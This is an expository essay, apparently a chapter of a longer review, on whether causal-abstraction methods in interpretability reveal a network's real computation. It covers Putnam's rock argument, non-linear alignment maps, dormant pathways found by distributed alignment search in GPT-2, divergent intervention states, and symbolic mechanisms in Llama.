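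For the equality network, the fit is close enough to support a much stronger claim, at least for random objects and a rotation of the first hidden layer. That claim doesn't explain how the later layers compare the two relations, and it assumes that a rotation is a fair way to re-describe the network.

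## Whether every network implements every algorithm

The case for the two-relations algorithm depends on a search over rotations of a hidden layer. The definition of causal abstraction allows any reversible transformation of the layer, so a researcher can fit algorithms that no rotation would fit. Philosophers faced the same problem decades earlier when they asked what makes a physical object run a program.

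### Rocks, clocks and dials

The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in an appendix to a 1988 book that every ordinary physical object implements every finite-state automaton, a machine defined by a list of states and a rule for which state follows which. *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (Chalmers, 1996) applies the argument to a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between states A and B.

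1. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its surroundings keeps changing it.
2. Call the states it passes through in the first minute s₁, those in the second minute s₂, and so on up to s₇.
3. Define a as "s₁ or s₃ or s₅ or s₇", and b as "s₂ or s₄ or s₆".
4. Over the seven minutes the rock goes through a, b, a, b, a, b, a, which matches the automaton's sequence.

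Grouping the minutes differently would match any other automaton that takes no input. Similarly, John Searle claimed in 1992 that the wall behind him implemented the word processor WordStar, as Shagrir (2012) recounts in *Computation, implementation, cognition*. If claims like these are true, we learn nothing about a brain or a network from being told that it implements an algorithm.

Chalmers objects that the rock merely happened to go through this sequence. To implement the automaton, it would have to move from a to b no matter how it got into a, but in slightly different surroundings it might have moved to another state. The automaton may also have rules for states that never came up, such as "C leads to D", and Putnam's labels don't cover those.

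Chalmers then shows that an object can easily meet both requirements. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which is any part that reliably steps through a fixed sequence, and a dial, which is any part that stays as someone sets it, such as a mark on the surface. The rock's state is then [i, j], where i is the clock position and j is the dial position. With the dial at 1, the states [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on stand for the automaton's actual run. If that run never reaches C, then [1, 2] can stand for C, [2, 2] for whatever follows C, and so on. The rock now obeys every rule of the automaton, including those for states it never enters. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) attributes a similar point to Putnam, that someone free to define states arbitrarily can match the counterfactuals as well.

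This is why Chalmers also requires a separate part of the object for each component of the automaton's state. Philosophers disagree about whether this requirement solves the problem. Curtis Brown argues that finite automata of this kind still have trivial implementations if they take no input. Shagrir argues that one object could implement several different complex automata at once, even if it could not implement all of them.

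The problem that a rock can be said to implement every algorithm also arises for an equality network, because the researcher chooses the coordinates for each variable of the algorithm. This choice leaves enough freedom for the problem to return, even though the network seems much more constrained than a rock: it takes inputs, each variable has its own coordinates, and interchange interventions test what would happen if the network's state were different.

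### The theorem and its five assumptions

Sutter and colleagues prove that any algorithm for a task fits any network that solves the task, provided that the alignment map can be any reversible function. They make five assumptions:

- Someone could list the possible inputs, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images, but not of arbitrary real numbers.
- Two different inputs never produce the same hidden state, in any layer.
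- For every layer and every possible answer, some hidden state makes the later layers give that answer, without a tie.
- The network is large enough for each of the algorithm's variables to have its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in every layer.
- The network gives the correct answer to every input.

These assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second assumption. The third can fail if a model has too little capacity to produce every word in its vocabulary, but this seems to be rare in practice. Strictly speaking, the theorem does not cover the equality networks, because their objects are lists of real numbers, so the experiments matter more than the proof for these networks.

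The main idea of the proof is easiest to follow for one layer and an algorithm with one stored variable, v.

1. Give each hidden state that an input can produce a new code, which is a list of coordinates. Choose the codes so that any single coordinate is enough to identify the state. This is possible because the states fit in a list, while there are too many real numbers to list.
2. Assign the first coordinate to v. Since it identifies the input, it also fixes the value of v, whatever v may be.
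3. A swap joins the source's first coordinate to the rest of the base's code. If base and source differ, no input produces this mixture, so the map is still free to turn it into any unused hidden state.
4. The mixture identifies both the base and the source, and therefore also the answer that the algorithm gives after the swap. Let the map turn the mixture into an unused hidden state from which the later layers produce that answer.

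With (B, B, C, D) as the base and (A, A, C, D) as the source, the two-relations algorithm returns "false" after the swap and the first-object procedure returns "true". The map can fit either algorithm to the same network by turning the same mixed code into a hidden state that leads to that algorithm's output. It works like a lookup table with an entry for every combination of base and source, and the researcher fills in the entries by running the algorithm.

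The forum post *Refuting Searle's wall, Putnam's rock, and Johnson's popcorn* makes this objection about a simpler case. A list of consecutive integers can "implement" any Turing machine if we match the machine's Nth step with the integer N, but this matching only lists the steps.

The thirteen-neuron network violates the second assumption. It has the same hidden state for (1, 1, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 0), so swapping one state for the other doesn't change its output, whereas the first-object procedure would change its answer to "false". No alignment map, however complicated, can remove this difference. The theorem therefore doesn't apply to a network that really discards the objects, but trained equality networks seem to keep traces of them.

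### What gradient descent can find

The proof establishes that a suitable map exists, but not that anyone could find it. To see what is learnable, Sutter and colleagues replaced the rotation of distributed alignment search with a reversible neural network. Such a network splits the hidden state into two halves, a and b, and repeats a step of this form:

a′ = a + F(b)

b′ = b + G(a′)

F and G are small networks with trainable weights. Subtracting G(a′) from b′ recovers b, and subtracting F(b) from a′ then recovers a, so the map is reversible even if F and G are not. More steps, or larger F and G, allow more complicated maps.

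With ten-step non-linear maps, IIA on the hierarchical equality task was close to perfect in all three hidden layers, for both the two-relations algorithm and the first-relation procedure. With rotations, IIA fell substantially by the third layer. The non-linear maps alone therefore provide no evidence about which layer holds the relations.

The third-layer score is also suspicious because the weighted sum that follows that layer cannot compare two relations. If a non-linear map gets nearly every swap right, the map must make the comparison itself when it turns the altered coordinates back into a hidden state. The high score then partly measures what the map has learned to compute.

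Results from untrained networks support the same conclusion. Geiger and colleagues had found that rotations did no better than chance on small networks with random weights. But the most complex non-linear maps reached over 80% accuracy in the first layer of such a network, in the best of five runs, even though the network had not learned the task.

This is consistent with the theorem, even though the theorem assumes that the network solves the task. The proof uses that assumption only for runs in which the swap leaves the hidden state unchanged. When base and source are different random inputs, the map can turn nearly every mixture into a state that leads to the required answer, even if the network answers ordinary inputs incorrectly.

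In the most telling experiment, the researchers knew which algorithm was the right one. The task used three comparisons, P, Q and R, each of which checks whether two objects match, and the answer was

(P and Q) or (Q and R)

One algorithm stores the values of "P and Q" and "Q and R". The other stores the values of "Q" and "P or R", and answers "true" if both are true. Sutter and colleagues trained one network to hold the first algorithm's variables in its second layer, and another network to hold the other algorithm's variables in that layer. They then froze the networks and tested both algorithms on each.

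| Variables the network learned to store | Variables tested | IIA with a rotation | IIA with a non-linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| "P and Q", "Q and R" | Q, "P or R" | about 0.75 | nearly 1.00 |
| Q, "P or R" | Q, "P or R" | about 1.00 | about 1.00 |
| Q, "P or R" | "P and Q", "Q and R" | about 0.65 | about 1.00 |

The rotation picked out the right algorithm both times. The non-linear maps could barely tell the two apart.

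### Language models that have learned nothing

Sutter and colleagues also tested language models on a name-prediction task. For example, after "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm stores one truth value, which records whether the giver is the first person named. If so, the answer is the second name, and otherwise it is the first.

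One experiment swapped half of the coordinates in a middle layer of four Pythia models, which had 31 million to 410 million parameters. Only the two larger models learned the task in training. But with a non-linear map, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) reached 100% in all four models while their weights were still random. After training, it was lower in the two smallest models.

The largest model began to do the task after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-step map gave nearly perfect interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) at every stage of training, so its score did not indicate when the model learned the task. With a rotation, IIA rose roughly in line with the model's accuracy and was nearly perfect only in the fully trained model.

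### Where the maps failed

The first-object procedure is an exception. Its IIA stayed near 50% under every kind of map, even though the theorem's argument suggests that some map should fit it. Sutter and colleagues found that the map scored below 0.55 even on its 1.28 million training swaps. When trained on only 1,000 swaps, it scored over 0.99 on them. They conclude that the map probably lacked the capacity for such a complicated function, and that the hidden states did contain the information about w. But 1,000 swaps are few enough to memorise, so the 0.99 shows little more than that the map could tell those hidden states apart.

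For the name task, even complex maps also found no alignment in the untrained model when the training and test sentences had no names in common. In the main experiment, the test sentences were new but could use names from the training sentences. Without shared names, the trained model still scored perfectly with a non-linear map and reasonably well with a rotation.

Geiger and colleagues (2025) overstate such failures when they write that the required interventions "could not even be learned using multi-layered reversible neural networks". This is true of the first-object procedure, but the maps for the two-relations algorithm, the first-relation procedure and the name algorithm were learned and did well on swaps they had not been trained on.

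Geiger and colleagues' claim that the maps are difficult to find is better supported. In the smallest untrained language model, the search stopped improving between steps 4,000 and 6,000 and then suddenly succeeded. For the two smaller models, it worked only with extra numerical precision and a higher learning rate. In one of five separately trained copies of the largest model, the search found no alignment, which Sutter and colleagues attribute to poor training of the map.

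### The circuit with an idle relation

A circuit from Geiger and colleagues shows what can go wrong without any learning. Unit d₂ computes the complete answer, and the output copies it. Unit d₁ computes w = x but is unused, so it has no effect on the output. The re-description defines R₁ as d₁ and R₂ as whether d₁ equals d₂. The table traces one swap, with (A, A, C, D) as the base and (A, B, C, C) as the source.

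| Stage | First value | Second value |
|---|---|---|
| The circuit's units on the base | d₁ = true | d₂ = false |
| The same state, re-described | R₁ = true | R₂ = false |
| R₁ replaced with its value on the source | R₁ = false | R₂ = false |
| Turned back into the circuit's units | d₁ = false | d₂ = true |

The output copies d₂ and is therefore "true", as the two-relations algorithm predicts. Every other swap works too, so IIA is 100%.

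The algorithm's final step takes place in the last row. To recover d₂, the researcher has to work out whether R₁ equals R₂, and the circuit then only copies the result. The comparison happens in the map, as it does for the third layer of the equality network.

It is also hard to say where R₂ is in the circuit. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) notes more generally that even if two models agree under all corresponding interventions, this need not tell us where the simpler model's variables are in the other one. In the circuit, R₂ is a relation between two units, one of which is idle.

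The circuit implements the algorithm only in the sense that someone can control it by thinking in terms of R₁ and R₂. The circuit never compares two stored relations. Anyone who wants a definition that excludes this circuit has to say which maps are acceptable and why.

### Allowing only linear maps

The most common answer is to allow only rotations or other linear maps, which would exclude the circuit. Suppose its units store true as 1 and false as 0, and the output is "true" when d₂ is above one half. After a partial swap in rotated coordinates, d₂ is a sum of one number from the source and one from the base. Applying a threshold to such a sum cannot compare two relations, so IIA could not exceed 75%.

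The usual justification is the linear representation hypothesis, which holds that networks encode information in linear subspaces of their hidden layers. A subspace may be a single direction or a plane across many neurons. One rival hypothesis holds that individual neurons have a special role, and another that information can be encoded in any non-linear form.

A fair amount of evidence supports the linear hypothesis. Geiger and colleagues list studies that found linearly represented variables in language models, for tasks from arithmetic to factual recall, and they knew of no pretrained large language model that represents a causal variable non-linearly. But most of these studies searched only for linear representations, so they would have missed non-linear ones. Sutter and colleagues ask what a method that assumes the linear hypothesis can teach us about it.

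A better reason to look for values that lie along a direction is that the next layer can respond to them directly, because it begins by taking weighted sums. The rest of the network may never use a value that only a ten-step reversible network can extract.

In *Programmable Semantic Interventions*, Muratore and Mathis (2026) use a method that learns which part of a language model's state carries a variable. They keep the method linear because a successful match is weaker evidence when the alignment is non-linear. A linear edit also has a definite size, which they can compare with the changes that ordinary swaps produce.

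For the equality task, the best argument seems to be that a rotation cannot compare the two relations. It can only combine part of the source's state with part of the base's, so if the answer depends on whether the two relations match, the later layers must have compared them. This is a good reason to trust the first-layer result for the trained equality network more than any of the non-linear scores.

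A researcher who allows only rotations may still wrongly reject an algorithm whose variables the network uses. The recurrent networks that repeat sequences, for example, hold variables that no rotation can separate. Networks are non-linear functions, so in principle they need not encode everything linearly. Linear maps can also produce misleading results, so linearity is not enough to make a result trustworthy.

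### Charging for complexity

A more flexible approach allows non-linear maps but counts their complexity against them. In the three-comparison task, maps with a single reversible step still distinguished the two algorithms. For the algorithm that stores "P and Q" and "Q and R", even very small maps came close to perfect IIA. For the other, no single-step map of any width reached a perfect score in the second layer. The difference disappeared with ten-step maps, so the comparison was informative only when the maps were simple.

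Training also reduces how complex the map needs to be. Early in training, only maps with more than two steps could match the name algorithm perfectly in the largest language model, but one- and two-step maps eventually did too. We would expect this if training makes the relevant information easier to use.

It is hard to decide how much complexity is too much. Researchers had a similar argument about probes, which are small models trained to predict a variable from a network's hidden states. A powerful probe may learn to compute the variable itself, in which case its success reveals little about the network. Some researchers proposed controlling for how much a probe could memorise. Others proposed reporting accuracy at each level of complexity or measuring description length. Sutter and colleagues say that this debate was never resolved. They use the term "non-linear representation dilemma"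 for the choice between linear maps, which are restrictive, and unrestricted maps, which are uninformative.

To find out whether a score reflects training, a researcher can run the same search on an untrained network of the same size. This comparison may make a general rule for weighing accuracy against complexity unnecessary. An eight-step map's perfect score on a trained language model is no evidence of what the model learned, because the untrained model scores just as well. A rotation's score is much stronger evidence. However, the comparison cannot show which of two algorithms a trained network uses, because a flexible map could fit both.

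### Explanations that carry over to new inputs

Sutter and colleagues also suggest that a map should work beyond the data on which it was learned. The test with new names supports this, because it separated the trained language model from the untrained one even with a non-linear map. The map for the untrained model had apparently learned facts about particular names.

Testing a map on new inputs is not always so informative. The equality networks' test swaps also used new objects, since every object is a fresh list of random numbers, yet the untrained network scored over 80%. Those lists came from the same range as the training lists, and the map could learn something about sameness that held throughout that range. Each name, by contrast, has its own vector, so what a map learns about Juana may not help it with other names. A harder test for the equality networks would train the map on one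 range of numbers and score it on another.

Geiger and colleagues keep the liberal definition and ask which implementations make good explanations. They argue that if we cared about only one fixed set of inputs, we would need little more than perfect control over the answers. But researchers often want to know how a system will change with more training, and they are interested in open-ended tasks.

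The liberal definition leaves out whether an inner state is a natural part of how a system works, and this matters for prediction. The prediction that a child who can match pairs of faces will also match pairs of arrows depends on both leading to the same inner state. There is some reason to expect this if that state is a natural part of how the child works, but none if it exists only under a lookup table that someone built from the faces, because the table has no entries for arrows.

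The best evidence that internal variables can predict behaviour in this way comes from a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues, who used them to predict whether language models would still answer correctly after a task's conditions changed. Geiger and colleagues interpret the results as showing that a model tends to answer correctly when it has matched the new input to an algorithm it already uses. On this reading, the internal state carries information about whether the match succeeded that the answer alone does not.

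This supports looking inside the network, but it does not settle which maps to allow. Huang and colleagues used only linear maps, so their results cannot show that a non-linear map would have predicted less well. They also started with an algorithm that already described the model and did not compare its predictions with those of rival algorithms. For the equality network, a researcher could fit the two-relations algorithm with a rotation and the first-object procedure with a sufficiently large non-linear map, then compare how well each predicts the network's mistakes on nearly identical objects. If the non-linear fit predicted them just as well, restricting the search to rotations would be much harder to defend.

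## Whether an intervention reveals the network's own computation

Restricting the search to rotations stops the alignment map from doing the comparison itself. But a swap still combines parts of two hidden states into a new one, which the later layers may process in a way they never process an ordinary state. If the network then gives the predicted answer, it can compute that answer from the altered state, but it may normally compute its answers differently.

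### A neuron that varies and a neuron that matters

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example small enough to check by hand. A network takes one number x and computes three hidden neurons and an output:

h₁ = x, h₂ = 0, h₃ = x

output = 0 · h₁ + 2 · h₂ + 1 · h₃

The output always equals x, and only h₃ carries x to the output. The neuron h₁ varies with the input but has an output weight of zero, so it is called disconnected. The neuron h₂ is called dormant because it is zero on every input, although its output weight is 2.

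Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source. The hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Swapping h₁ alone gives (5, 0, 1), and the output is still 1. Swapping h₂ alone replaces zero with zero. But a rotation can also pick out the direction halfway between these two neurons:

d = (1, 1, 0)/√2

The base state's coordinate along d is 1/√2 and the source state's is 5/√2. To give the base state the source's coordinate, we add 4/√2 times d, which raises h₁ and h₂ by 2 each. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 · 2 + 1 = 5.

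The network now outputs the source's number, although h₃ has not changed. The intervention took the difference between the inputs from h₁ and changed the output through h₂. This happens for every base and source, so a researcher who looked only at the outputs would give d an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%, even though the route through h₂ is never active on ordinary inputs.

### A direction in GPT-2

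Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 Small. They used sentences that name two people, repeat one name as the giver of something, and stop just before the receiver's name. The model should supply the name that was not repeated. Earlier researchers had found that some components in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and later components use this signal to copy the other name. The feed-forward part of layer 8 lies between these two groups of components and contributes almost nothing.

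That feed-forward part has 3,072 hidden numbers but passes only 768 numbers on to the rest of the model. At least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden state are therefore disconnected, like h₁. DAS nevertheless found a direction in this hidden state that seemed to hold the position of the names. For comparison, DAS was also run on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output.

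The table shows how much each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100% means the model preferred the wrong name, on average, after the swap.

| What the swap replaced | Fall in preference | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward state | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in it | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| That direction without its disconnected component | 13.5% | 0.2% |
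| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned direction in it | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| That direction without its disconnected component | 127.5% | 63.1% |

In the feed-forward part, most of the effect depended on a component that cannot affect anything by itself. In the residual stream, removing the comparable component made little difference. (No part of the residual stream is strictly disconnected, so there they removed what the name-copying components cannot read.)

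The feed-forward result held on test sentences with new names, objects, places and templates, so it did not depend on particular training sentences. Makelov and colleagues could find a direction with a stronger effect even after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers, so what the layer had learned can't explain that direction. They expect similar directions in most feed-forward layers that lie between two communicating components, because the residual stream carries the signal past such layers whether or not they use it.

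### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom helped develop DAS, respond in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. Their first objection is that h₃, the one neuron everyone agrees is the real route, also fails the test of removing the disconnected component.

In the three-neuron network, the output responds only to the direction (0, 2, 1). The component of h₃ in that direction is (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap that uses this shortened vector moves the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of to 5, so it keeps 20% of the effect.

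That figure depends on using a vector shorter than 1. A swap along the same line requires a vector of length 1, which moves the output all the way to 5. Wu and colleagues write that rescaling would make the loss larger, but it makes the loss smaller. Even with rescaling, the test can't tell the two directions apart when the output is a single number. Removing the disconnected component of d leaves the same line, (0, 2, 1), so d passes as well. GPT-2's feed-forward layer outputs 768 numbers, so a difference could show there.

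Wu and colleagues' second objection is that the measure treats a swap that lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025 as a fall of about 50%, although no answer changes. They regard flipping 4.2% of answers as a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues argue that it is unreasonable to expect one component to flip the answer alone, since GPT-2 typically favours the right name by about 33 to 1 and several components contribute to that preference.

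A further experiment, on facts, gives weaker evidence about the network's own computation. It used learned directions to make a larger GPT-2 model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, but each direction was trained and tested on the same pair of facts. Wu and colleagues point out that such a direction is consistent with a trivial algorithm that always returns the source's answer, and that it may not work for any other fact.

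More fundamentally, researchers disagree about what to call an effect like this once it is well established. Wu and colleagues would treat it as "evidence of latent causal structure rather than a worrisome illusion". They compare the three-neuron network to the formula x − x + x. Swapping along d raises the output by 4, and swapping along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4, so the network can be described as holding two copies of x whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues accept that a rotation of this toy network makes d look like the real route. They doubt that cancelling copies are common in language models, and the result with random weights supports their view.

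Both descriptions are accurate about what the network can be made to do. But whether a network judges two pairs by comparing two relations depends on how it processes ordinary inputs. A pathway that only a swap can activate is no evidence either way, even if we don't call it an illusion.

### States that no input produces

No input can produce the altered state (3, 2, 1), because h₂ is always zero without the intervention. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, call such states divergent. Swaps create them easily. Suppose a network's normal states fill a disc of radius 1 centred at (0, 0). Combining the first coordinate of (1, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the disc, 1.41 from its centre. The only convex shapes that contain every such combination of their own points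 are boxes with sides parallel to the axes.

Grant and colleagues also measured divergence for three common intervention methods in language models, including a version of DAS. The altered states were further from the normal ones than separate samples of normal states were from each other.

Some divergence is harmless. If a difference has no effect on the later layers, as h₁ has no effect on the output, it can't have caused the answer. The same is true if the later layers respond only to a coordinate's sign, and the swap gives the coordinate an unusual size without changing its sign. Whether a divergence matters also depends on the claim, because one that doesn't change the final answer can still mislead someone studying an intermediate layer.

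Divergence does damage when it activates a hidden pathway. In one of their examples, a state (a, b, c, e) feeds three ReLU units:

u₁ = max(0, 0.75a + 0.25b + 0.5e − 0.5)

u₂ = max(0, b − 0.5)

u₃ = max(0, a + b − c − e)

The network answers "A" if the three add up to more than zero, and "B" otherwise.

| State | u₁, u₂, u₃ | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
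| (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), altered | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |

Only the first four states are normal. To turn a B into an A, a researcher adds the average difference between the two kinds, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B state gives the last row. The answer changes as intended, but only because of u₃, which is zero on every normal state.

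Grant and colleagues then move the altered state to the nearest mixture of the two A states, and the answer goes back to "B". They take this to confirm that divergence caused the effect. But the mixture lies halfway between two real A states, and no input produces it either, so the confirmation is weaker than it seems.

An altered state can also give the expected answer in the contexts a researcher tests and a wrong answer in others. They extend the example with a third answer, "C", and a number that represents the context. The alteration looks entirely successful when the context is 0.7, but when it is 0.8 the altered state produces "C", which the unaltered network never does in that context.

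Changing the loss used to train the search can reduce divergence. For each swap, the target is the average of normal states in which the algorithm's variables have the values that the swapped state should have. The modified loss penalises the swapped state's distance from this target along the coordinates assigned to the variables. Divergence is measured as the average distance the swapped states would have to move to match the normal ones. On simulated states with ten classes, training with the modified loss instead of the usual one reduced divergence from 0.032 to 0.007, and IIA stayed above 0.99. In a language model with seven billion parameters, adding an earlier version of the loss also reduced divergence without lowering IIA, provided it had a small weight.

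Alignments trained with the modified loss transferred better to classes left out of training. Across 30 training runs, divergence accounted for 73% of the variation in how well the alignments transferred. But those runs used different losses, so the loss could have improved transfer other than through divergence. Grant and colleagues also warn that a state can be close to the normal range and still activate a hidden pathway.

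### When a part does more than the whole

A hidden pathway is one reason a learned swap might have too large an effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz ask more generally how much of a learned effect the network itself produces. They compare the learned effect with the effect of swapping the whole state at the same place, which involves no training and transfers everything the network has computed there.

Let Δ be the source state minus the base state, and let w be the rate at which the output changes with each number in the state. If we ignore curvature, swapping the whole state changes the output by w · Δ, and swapping along a direction d of length 1 changes it by (w · d)(d · Δ). For a complete set of perpendicular directions d₁, …, dₙ,

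Σᵢ (w · dᵢ)(dᵢ · Δ) = w · Δ

since the components of a vector along perpendicular directions add up to the vector. The effects of the parts therefore add up to the effect of the whole. One part can exceed the whole only if the others, taken together, push the output back.

The three-neuron network has no curvature, so the sum is exact there. The direction d contributes +4, (1, −1, 0)/√2 contributes −4, and h₃ contributes +4. The total is 4, which equals the change from 1 to 5.

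How large a part's effect can get depends on the angle θ between w and Δ. The best direction lies halfway between them, and its effect relative to the whole is

½(1 + 1/cos θ)

At 45°, this is 1.21. For tasks with two possible answers, Tanyel and Ayvaz found a median angle of 79.7° just before the output, which gives about 3.3. A search that is rewarded for larger effects will tend towards this halfway direction, even if that direction isolates the variable no better.

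The study tested 14 language models with 124 million to 32 billion parameters. Just before the output, swapping the whole state has exactly the same effect as replacing the whole input. The swaps learned by distributed alignment search (DAS) had a larger effect than this in 1,103 of 1,168 combinations of model and task. The median effect in each model was between 1.64 and 3.00 times as large. The study then changed only the training objective, to a squared error that is smallest when the swap has the same effect as replacing the input. With this objective, the effect of the learned swaps typically differed from that of replacing the input by 3.0%.

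In the six smallest models, swapping the direction learned by DAS had a larger effect than swapping the whole state at 16,489 of 18,221 locations. At a verb in one film review, swapping the whole state moved the answer 9% as much as replacing the input did, while swapping a learned direction moved it 86% as much. Holding the model's attention fixed removed most of that excess. Here the squared error helped only when its target was the whole-state effect at that location. There was still an excess when the target was the effect of replacing the whole input.

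Testing on new inputs doesn't expose interventions that have a larger effect than replacing the input itself. On one benchmark's test prompts, it was possible for a direction to exceed that effect in 224 cases, and distributed alignment search (DAS) found one that did in 223 of them. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) can also hide an excessive effect, because it counts correct answers and can't rise once all of them are correct.

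An effect larger than the whole state's doesn't prove that a direction is wrong. The residual-stream direction that Makelov and colleagues trust had an effect of 140.7%, compared with 123.6% for the whole state. But a larger effect isn't stronger evidence that the network uses a direction, so we need other tests to find out whether it does.

### The equality network under the same checks

The rotation Geiger and colleagues found in the first layer of their equality network could suffer from any of these problems, but the task rules out the simplest one. Suppose the swap opened a dormant route that only added some amount to the output, depending on the first pair in each of the two inputs. Such an addition can't compare two relations, for the same reason that the last hidden layer can't, so IIA could not exceed 0.75 on balanced swaps. The scores were between 0.88 and 1.00. A dormant route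 could explain them only if it entered before the final comparison and took part in it correctly.

The network's architecture also gives some evidence that the intervention reveals its own computation. Nothing bypasses the first hidden layer, so that layer can't be an idle component like the feed-forward part in GPT-2. The layer's 16 numbers feed another 16, so most of it isn't disconnected by design. Neither point is conclusive, because the three-neuron network has no bypass either, and training can leave some directions with almost no influence.

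The equality task offers an unusually good test for divergence. If the base is (A, A, B, C) and the source is (D, E, F, F), swapping the first relation should make the network behave as it does on (D, E, B, C), which is an ordinary input. In the thirteen-neuron network, the swapped state is identical to the state on this combined input. In a trained network, we could measure the distance between the two. A swap that uses only one or two coordinates may leave some details of the base's first two objects in the state, so it would be fairer to compare the swapped state with the nearest normal state that has the same two relations.

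The combined input is also a better baseline than swapping the entire first layer. Swapping the entire layer replaces both relations, so the network gives the source's own answer. On balanced swaps, that answer matches the algorithm's prediction only half the time, so a learned rotation would beat this baseline simply because the baseline replaces both relations. The combined input lets us test whether the rotation's swap changes the margin between "true" and "false" by more than replacing w and x in the input does. If it does, the search may have amplified a weak trace of the relation until the answers flipped.

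| Check | Problem it could reveal | Results for the equality network |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of really replacing the first pair | A learned effect larger than the network's own | Not reported |
| Swaps with new objects | A rotation fitted to its training swaps | The original scores come from training swaps; Sutter and colleagues later used new ones |
| The same search on an untrained network | A search that can produce the answers without any training | Reported in the original study; IIA stayed at chance for small hidden layers |
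| Distance from normal states | Swapped states that may activate hidden pathways | Not reported |

The two checks with results are useful, but the GPT-2 direction would have passed the check on new inputs. An untrained network is a better control for the search than for the route because it can't show which parts of the trained network are normally active. The two missing checks are the most relevant to whether the network itself uses the coordinates that the rotation found.

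*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) treats IIA as an estimate of an average over a stated set of inputs and swaps, with a margin of error. By a standard bound, a score from 1,000 random swaps is accurate to within about 4.3 percentage points, with 95% confidence. A researcher who keeps checking the score and stops when it looks good needs a wider margin. The choice of swaps also matters, because replacing one variable at a time and replacing several at once are different tests, and their scores support different claims.

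### What a success or a failure supports

A successful swap is evidence that part of the network's state can control the answer as the algorithm requires, for the kinds of input and swap tested. To conclude that the network normally gets its answer this way, we also need evidence that ordinary inputs change that part of the state, and that later layers respond to those changes as they do to the swap. This is likely for the equality network, because few coordinates are involved and they must interact with the second relation. If the swapped states and their margins also matched those on the combined inputs, there would be little reason left to suspect that the swap works through a pathway the network doesn't normally use.

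A failed swap supports a weaker conclusion, and how weak depends on what the researcher swapped. If swapping a learned part of a component's state fails, the search may have missed a better part. The network may also store the same information elsewhere, or have backup components that take over when the original is disturbed, as Makelov and colleagues note. If swapping a component's whole state fails, as it does for GPT-2's feed-forward layer, a poor choice of direction can't be the reason. The component then makes no net difference to the answer under that swap, unless a backup hides its effect.

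The failed search for a stored copy of w is the most important negative result for equality. The search was learned, so it can't rule out a copy that no rotation separates. It is still stronger evidence than most negative results, because the same method found a relation in the same layer and found the stored words in BERT.

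## Relational tasks in pretrained language and vision models

The equality networks learned only one task. Large language models are trained to predict text, not specifically to judge whether two pairs of objects show the same relation, yet many can pick up a relational rule from two examples in a prompt. They are too large for the exhaustive checks that were possible on the thirteen-neuron network, so researchers mostly swap or remove individual components and see how the answers change.

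### A rule over meaningless words

Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, turned the ABA and ABB patterns that Marcus had played to babies into prompts. Each prompt has two complete examples and an unfinished one, all made from random fragments of words:

- iac, ilege, iac
- ptest, yi, ptest
- ks, ixe, ?

The pattern is ABA, so the answer is "ks". If the examples followed ABB, it would be "ixe". No fragment appears in more than one example, so associations between particular fragments don't help. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model with 70 billion parameters, gets 95% of these right.

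Because different procedures can give the same answers, reliable success on this task does not by itself suggest symbol processing, though Yang and colleagues think it does. They also looked for the procedure itself.

They searched the model's attention heads, the parts of a transformer that move information between positions in a text. At each position, a head computes a list of numbers called a query and compares it with a key from every position so far. It then copies a weighted mixture of the values stored at those positions:

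output = Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ

The better the query matches key j, the larger the weight aⱼ, and the weights add up to 1. The queries and keys determine which words a head copies from, and the values determine what it copies. A head can therefore find a word by its identity and copy something else about it, such as its position.

Yang and colleagues propose a procedure with three groups of heads:

- **Symbol abstraction heads**, in early layers, act on the third word of each example. They match "iac" with the earlier "iac" and copy only its place in the example. The result is a variable, A for the first place or B for the second.
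- **Symbolic induction heads**, in middle layers, act at the end of the prompt. They read the variables at the third words of the finished examples and predict that A comes next.
- **Retrieval heads**, in later layers, use A to find the word in the first place of the unfinished example, and copy "ks".

The variable works as a pointer, because A refers to "iac" in one line and "ks" in another. The equality networks did not need pointers, since their input positions were fixed.

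### Swapping the variable but not the word

To separate variables from words, the team built pairs of prompts that have the same answer but follow different rules.

| Prompt | Finished examples | Unfinished example | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base (ABA) | iac, ilege, iac; ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ks |
| Source (ABB) | ilege, iac, iac; yi, ptest, ptest | ixe, ks | ks |
| Base, with the source's variable | iac, ilege, iac; ptest, yi, ptest | ks, ixe | ixe |

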